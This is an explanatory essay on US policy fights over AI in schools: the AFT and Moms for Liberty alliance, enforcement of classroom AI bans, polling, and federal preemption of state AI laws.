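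The Los Angeles vote bears on whether states need to act at all. Catharyn Shelton, who studies educational technology at Northern Arizona University, told Education Week that overworked schools will not cut back unless a law makes them. Meg Leta Jones, the Georgetown professor, prefers that parents and schools make their own rules, because communities differ. Los Angeles acted without a state law, but only after months of pressure from organised parents, which many smaller districts would not have.

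### Why are AI bans hard to enforce?

A district can block the ChatGPT website on its network fairly easily, but removing AI from programs that pupils already use for other purposes is much harder. If a 12-year-old in New York types a history question into Google on a school Chromebook, Google's Gemini may answer her on the search page even though she hasn't opened a chatbot. To prevent this, the district would need a setting that turns the feature off, or a different search engine.

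Companies can also add AI to software after a school has approved it. Iowa's checklist may not catch this, because a board has to complete it only when it adopts or renews a device program. The AFT's contract with Microsoft gives districts the kind of off switch a ban needs, but it does not cover general search engines, and Google has not signed it.

The rules also have to define AI. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Axios that technology has "a lot of benefits" for pupils with special needs and those learning English. A ban on every AI tool could take away translation programs or software that reads text aloud. Iowa exempted assistive technology from its screen limit, and a sensible AI ban would do the same, but pupils might use any exempted tool for something else.

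Teachers would have to settle many of these cases themselves. In an NPR/Ipsos poll cited by Axios, 55 percent of teachers said pupils mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, which suggests that many would welcome limits. But more than half said their school had given them no guidance on how to handle it. Without guidance, one teacher may decide that a grammar checker that rewrites a paragraph breaks the ban, while another allows it.

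## Why did the two groups agree on this, and what still divides them?

The two groups most likely agreed because parents of every political persuasion are wary of AI, so both could criticise chatbots without upsetting their supporters. Each also had something to gain from appearing beside an old enemy. They still disagree about the Trump administration and who should decide for a child. The AFT has also campaigned against federal bills that would override state AI laws, while Moms for Liberty has apparently taken no position on the issue.

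### Do they share an opponent?

Weingarten explained the agreement by saying that both groups were up against the technology companies' money. John Rogers, an education policy professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who has followed Moms for Liberty since 2021, has a related theory. He told NBC News that the group's earlier fights over books often became personal because activists accused teachers and librarians of grooming children. Criticism of companies and devices has broader appeal and "opens up space for other strange alliances", he says in *Conservative parents and teachers unions become unlikely allies fighting tech in schools*, NBC News Clone's copy of the NBC report.

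It is plausible that a librarian might join people who call her a groomer in opposing the maker of a maths app, even though she would not campaign with them on other issues.

A common opponent explains the union's behaviour less well. The national unions, including the AFT, have defended technology in schools, according to the same report, and three AI companies pay for the AFT's training academy. In May, Sparks reported that Weingarten said these companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the academy's curriculum. She complained that they were slow to accept the union's privacy and safety standards because they would have to change their products. Moms for Liberty also expects to go on working with companies it is in dispute with, and has signed the same White House pledge as Amazon and Google.

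Their complaints also differ. Moms for Liberty objects mainly to companies taking data that belongs to families and weakening parents' control. The AFT shares the concern about data, but it also wants to tax the companies and have the federal government develop AI safety research and teacher training independently of the companies. Moms for Liberty's AI programme includes no similar tax.

### What do parents and voters think?

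The evidence better supports the theory that both groups were following their members. Count on Mothers, a nonpartisan research firm, worked with researchers at the University of Chicago and University College London to survey 2,290 American mothers with a child under 21 at home between 20 October and 30 November 2025. About a third were open to AI in schools with proper oversight, and 20 percent wanted schools to limit children's exposure to it. Only 6 percent saw AI as a "positive force" and had few reservations (Klein, 2026, *Moms Across the Political Spectrum Urge Caution on AI in Schools*).

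About 30 percent of the mothers were conservative, 28 percent liberal and 40 percent moderate. The survey report did not give separate results for each group, which weakens the claim in Klein's headline. But even if all of the enthusiastic 6 percent were conservative, they would be only a fifth of the conservative mothers. The same arithmetic applies to the liberals, so about four in five or more of the mothers on each side were not enthusiastic.

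Klein also cites the annual PDK poll on education, conducted in June 2025, in which nearly seven in ten parents did not support schools using AI software to store and analyse pupils' grades and other personal information. Moms for Liberty and the AFT both take a similar position on data.

A third poll does report its results by party. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Voters chose between two visions of AI. In one, humans stay in charge, society protects children, and companies answer for the harm they cause. In the other, AI advances quickly with few rules. Eighty-nine percent of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 chose the first vision, as did 73 percent of those who voted for Trump. Only 14 percent of the Trump voters chose the second.

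The institute campaigns for strict limits on AI, and its questions favoured the answers it wanted. For example, 77 percent of voters agreed that companies must not "exploit children" by creating emotional attachment, but hardly anyone approves of exploiting children. Another question asked voters to choose between protecting human relationships from AI and letting AI serve as "tutors, coaches, or companions". Someone who dislikes AI girlfriends but likes AI tutors had no suitable answer. Fairer wording would probably have narrowed the 73-to-14 gap among Trump voters, though it is a very large gap to close.

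About three-quarters of voters in the poll supported Descovich's idea that companies should have to test chatbots for mental health risks before releasing them, much as drugmakers test drugs.

Corey DeAngelis, a research fellow at the Heritage Foundation, told NBC News that concern about school technology "cuts across partisan lines" more than any issue he had seen in a long time. The polls support him on the general concern, and they predate Weingarten's remark, so the groups' agreement cannot have caused the opinion they measured. But the two groups' proposals conflict over what should happen when a parent approves of a chatbot that a law would ban, and none of the published poll questions covered this.

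### What does each side gain?

Weingarten had wanted to reach conservatives since at least 2025. She told NBC News that the cooperation over ed tech "shows that we're not enemies" and that the two sides "may have a difference on an issue or two". But in her "extremists" speech of July 2023, Stanford reported, she had accused such conservatives of wanting to end public education, not improve it. "An issue or two" also greatly understates five years of argument over closures, books, race and gender.

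Her wish to reach conservatives helps explain why she advertised the agreement, but the union had its own reasons to seek limits on chatbots.

She also had a practical reason to look for conservative partners. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, and a campaign with only Democratic supporters would have had little influence there. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* describes this reasoning among campaigners for AI limits. It focuses on Humans First, a group that got more than 60 Trump loyalists to sign a letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. The article also reports an accusation that the wider movement hires Republicans as "cover" for a Democratic agenda. That accusation does not fit Moms for Liberty, because there is no sign that the AFT has paid the group, and Descovich was already warning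 the White House about AI in December 2025.

Moms for Liberty stood to gain new supporters. Most of the candidates it endorsed in contested races in 2023 lost. A campaign about laptops and chatbots can attract parents who disliked its campaigns about books. DeAngelis sees an opportunity for conservatives, especially those who want the government to subsidise private schooling, "to make inroads" with parents who had not supported groups on the right before.

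A mother who comes to trust a conservative group because of its work on screens may later listen to it on vouchers, which are public money that parents can spend on private schools. In that case, the union will have helped its opponents, since the AFT's ten-point plan warns against "letting AI and vouchers further defund public education". Weingarten presumably hopes instead that conservative parents who campaign with teachers will think better of teachers' unions. Either could happen, and both groups can support a limit on chatbots without knowing which will.

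Rogers and DeAngelis are outside observers, and neither group has described its motives in these terms. A group can also benefit politically from a concern that is sincere.

### The Common Core precedent

The left and right had joined forces over schools before. In 2010 governors and state education chiefs published the Common Core, a set of standards for what pupils should know in maths and English by the end of each grade. More than 40 states adopted it, partly because the Obama administration favoured states that did so when awarding competitive federal grants.

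Conservatives saw the Common Core as a federal takeover of the curriculum. Critics on the left objected to the tests that came with the standards and to the influence of the Gates Foundation, a major funder. Bill Gates told legislators in 2009 that the standards would create "a large uniform base of customers eager to buy products". *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), published by the World Socialist Web Site, quotes this remark and treats the union's work with Microsoft as a repeat of its conduct over the Common Core. The site belongs to a socialist party hostile to the union's leaders, but the comparison is reasonable. The AFT supported the Common Core and took Gates Foundation grants, though Weingarten called in 2013 for a delay before states used the new tests to judge pupils and teachers.

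Opponents of the Common Core had more success stopping it than replacing it. Several states withdrew, and in 2015 Congress barred the federal government from pressing states to adopt the standards. But some of the states that withdrew wrote new standards much like the old ones. The opponents had never agreed on an alternative, because those on the right wanted local control and many on the left mainly wanted less testing.

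Chatbots are a harder problem for such a coalition. The Common Core was a government programme, so its opponents could succeed by getting the government to drop it. Companion chatbots will stay on the market unless a government acts, so their opponents have to agree on what the law should say. The Common Core is a more encouraging precedent for blocking a federal law that both left and right dislike, as opponents of preemption did in 2025.

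### The Pro-Human declaration and assembly

In March 2026 the AFT signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, an attempt to agree on principles before arguing about laws. Conservative, progressive and religious groups wrote it at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to the organisers' announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Its 33 principles fall under five headings, including keeping humans in charge and holding companies responsible. Labour groups such as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed alongside leading evangelicals.

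Groups can agree on principles more easily than on a bill. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, noted in its endorsement that some of the provisions on companies' liability "will need elaboration" before they could become policy. Liability is one of the subjects on which legislators disagree most.

The announcement suggests one possible reason Moms for Liberty did not sign. In it, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative signatory, accuses "Silicon Valley and the federal government" of a joint project to supplant human beings and their families. Moms for Liberty was then helping the federal government with its AI education plans, so appearing beside such a statement would have been awkward.

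The institute that organised the declaration held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, who had signed the declaration, both spoke. The World Socialist Web Site reported that Weingarten presented the union's new agreement with Microsoft there, and condemned her for sharing a platform with Bannon.

The speakers agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what they should be. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Curi does not mention Moms for Liberty. The conservatives with whom the AFT has most visibly worked on AI were thus willing to criticise the administration's policy or demand a tougher one, whereas Moms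 for Liberty has mostly praised that policy.

### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026, the day Semafor published its article, the White House sent Congress a list of proposals in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, a December 2025 executive order had called for these proposals on the grounds that differing state laws would burden companies and slow innovation.

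The framework's first section, on children, calls on Congress to give parents tools to manage privacy, screen time, content and accounts, and to require AI services that minors are likely to use to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also calls for age checks, but suggests that a parent's statement of the child's age might be enough. It does not propose to keep minors off any kind of chatbot.

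The last section is about preemption. Congress would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and states could no longer regulate AI development or penalise developers when somebody else used a model unlawfully. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, including laws to protect children. They could also decide where companies build data centres and how the state itself uses AI, including in public education.

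A law of general applicability covers everyone, whether or not they use AI. The framework's example is a ban on child sexual abuse material, which would apply to AI-generated images as well as photographs. California's companion chatbot law, however, applies only to chatbots. The state would have to argue either that the burden was not "undue" or that the framework's exception for "particular laws to protect children" covered it. The framework does not name laws like this one, but Congress could settle the question by naming them in a bill.

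Preemption on the White House's terms would threaten an important part of the AFT's programme but very little of what Moms for Liberty has drafted. The exception for public education would probably protect Moms for Liberty's model state law, which governs how public schools may use AI, and any state law that carried out the AFT's ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools. It would not cover a state law that banned companion chatbots for everyone under 16, as the union wants.

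Within days, Moms for Liberty welcomed the framework as "a significant step forward". In its statement, the group praised the tools for parents, the safeguards for children and the limits on data collection. Descovich said the framework made clear that "parents must hold the keys to the AI toolbox". The statement does not mention preemption.

### Has Moms for Liberty taken a side on preemption?

Moms for Liberty has no known public position on preemption. Supporters and opponents have both organised letters to Congress, and the group's name is on none of the letters examined here.

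In January, more than 40 conservative, free-market and industry groups signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), which asked for a temporary federal override while Congress wrote a national law. They argued that without one, a few states would in effect set the rules for the whole country, and small companies could not afford to comply with fifty different sets of rules.

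The AFT has opposed preemption since at least June 2025, when it objected to a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Two conservative groups, the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for Arizona Policy, also opposed the moratorium, and a director at the Family Research Council called it "completely unjustifiable", according to The Washington Stand. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A conservative family group could therefore oppose preemption without leaving Trump's coalition, which makes the silence of Moms for Liberty more noticeable.

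Moms for Liberty's principles give it reasons both to support and to oppose federal preemption of state AI laws. Descovich wants local communities to choose which AI tools their schools use, and the group has spent years campaigning for state laws. But she also quoted with approval the head of the Federal Trade Commission, who warned that overly broad rules could stifle innovation and undermine parents. The framework leaves school policy to the states, so the group would lose little by not taking a position. Opposing preemption would mean criticising one of the White House's main goals for AI.

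### The fight over the Great American AI Act

Preemption returned to Congress in the spring of 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were negotiating a bill that would override some state laws. On 21 May the AFT joined other groups in a letter to Trahan from Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group critical of large technology companies. The groups urged her to abandon the talks and pass federal rules that the states could add to.

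GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported on 5 June that the draft Great American AI Act would stop states from enforcing laws on AI development for three years. The bill's supporters said states could still regulate deployment, meaning how companies offer AI to the public and how people use it.

The AFT signed a second letter, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, which argues that this distinction would not hold, mainly because a company often has to retrain a model to change its behaviour, so a rule about behaviour can look like a rule about development. Over 130 groups sent the letter to congressional leaders on 18 June, according to Radio Free's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

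Suppose a state forbids chatbots to declare love to a 13-year-old. A chatbot company could filter such messages, but the letter says AI companies themselves treat filters as a thin last line of defence. If the company retrained its model instead, it could sue the state and argue that the law was preempted because it regulated development. The company might lose, but the letter says preemption "does not have to win in court to win", because a state attorney general with a small budget might drop the case before a court decided.

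The argument is strongest for rules about what a chatbot may say and weaker for a minimum age, because a company can turn children away without retraining a model. Even so, the letter cites a California bill, AB 1064, that would have blocked companies from offering children AI systems that posed certain risks. Its sponsors wrote it as a limit on deployment, but critics said it would force companies to change how they trained their models.

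State lawmakers also objected. More than 200 of them from 42 states, led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican, asked Congress to reject the draft's preemption clause, according to MacKenzie in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI Act*.

Fifty different state laws would be expensive for a small company, as supporters of preemption say, but this is not yet much of a problem with companion chatbots. California and New York both require crisis referrals and reminders at least every three hours, so a company could meet most of their requirements with one design. Conflicts would become more likely if some states set the minimum age at 16 and others at 18, though a company could then apply the higher age everywhere.

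### Could Congress trade state laws for child safety?

In June the White House offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and a bill against unauthorised digital copies of people if Congress would block state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws*.

Such a trade would test the agreement between the two groups. Moms for Liberty could accept federal protections for children and give up little of what it has asked the states to do. The AFT would have to give up future state laws on chatbots in exchange for federal ones that might be weaker. It had already rejected a similar exchange in the letter it signed against the Great American AI Act, on the grounds that Congress could pass the draft's useful parts at any time and "should not have to buy them".

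The KIDS Act, which the House passed that month, also has a preemption clause. The effect of such a clause depends on its wording. If the clause overrides only state laws that conflict with the federal one, California's chatbot law could mostly survive, because a company can suggest a break after three hours and also follow California's stricter rules. If it overrides every state law on the same subject, Californians could lose their right to sue chatbot companies under the state's law. A group that supports federal protections for children would need to know which kind of clause it was accepting.

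Congress had apparently not passed a general preemption law by early December 2026, and states had kept passing AI laws despite Trump's warnings, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can cancel state laws on their own authority, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on 29 November. If the centre is right, preemption will need a vote in Congress, where both left and right have opposed it before.

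### The First Lady's summit

The two groups reacted differently to Melania Trump's international summit on children and technology. On 25 March, six days after Weingarten's remark about Moms for Liberty, the First Lady walked into the East Room of the White House with a humanoid robot.

Descovich attended the summit's session at the State Department, where she met delegates from 45 countries. She had expected them to talk mostly about winning the AI race, but she wrote for Moms for Liberty the next day that "every speaker returned to a single, powerful theme of protecting children". In her account, which does not mention the robot, she called the summit a turning point after years in which school closures, falling attainment and unchecked technology had harmed children.

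In an AFT statement headed "Melania Trump's Push to Replace Teachers with Robots", Weingarten said the First Lady had "said the quiet part out loud", and she accused the administration of wanting to enrich "Big Tech billionaires". In May, Weingarten (2026) wrote in *Teachers union chief*, an opinion article for Fortune, that the administration aimed to weaken public education, make money from it and raise a "docile generation" that would not resist authoritarian rule.

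The two women agree that robots should not replace teachers. Descovich's account of the summit lists the principle that AI "must remain a tool—not a replacement for teachers", and Weingarten said that AI might be helpful "as a tool" but could never replace a teacher's relationship with pupils. They disagree about the administration's intentions. Descovich believes it wants to protect children and will listen to parents, while Weingarten believes it regards children as a market.

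This makes it difficult for the two groups to cooperate in Washington, because they would need to agree on whom to persuade and whom to blame. The AFT reported that Weingarten joined Sanders and other labour leaders on Capitol Hill in April to warn that children would suffer if the administration let technology companies make the decisions alone. Moms for Liberty could hardly have joined that event without losing some of its access to the White House. Iowa's legislators had a simpler task, since their bill on screen time did not require anyone to take a position on Trump.

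### Parent, teacher or legislature?

Both groups want public authorities to set some limits on AI. Within those limits, Moms for Liberty wants parents to decide, while the AFT wants to leave much of the decision to teachers. Descovich says parents, "not bureaucracies or algorithms", should control how AI is used in their children's education, and bureaucracies include school districts. The union's plan relies on "the judgment of trained educators".

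A seventh-grade teacher might want her class to question a chatbot about the Civil War and check its answers against library books. If two pupils' parents objected, she could still go ahead under the AFT's plan, provided the district's rules allowed it, because the union's ban on student-facing AI covers only elementary schools. Under Moms for Liberty's model policy, those two pupils would do a different activity, as would anyone whose parents had not returned a consent form.

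The teacher has a good case. She knows the subject, she will be in the room, and the exercise might teach pupils to distrust a confident answer. But a parent may know something the teacher doesn't, such as that their daughter has just given up a companion app she had become dependent on. A right to refuse would protect the girl even if her parents preferred not to explain why.

Legislators don't know the particular class or child, but they can require companies to test a product, which few parents or teachers could do. Their rules also protect children whose parents and teachers are not paying attention. This is the best argument for a minimum age for companion chatbots. It is less persuasive for chatbots used in a history lesson, where a teacher is present and the risk is smaller.

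The union does not always defer to teachers. Its elementary-school ban would stop a third-grade teacher from using an AI reading tutor, even if the teacher thought it would help a pupil. Moms for Liberty's consent rule would leave that teacher more room for judgement than the ban would.

Descovich told NBC News that when state unions defend parental rights, "we will stand with them every time". Iowa's limit on screen time met that condition, but a parental veto over classroom AI would be much harder for a teachers' union to accept.
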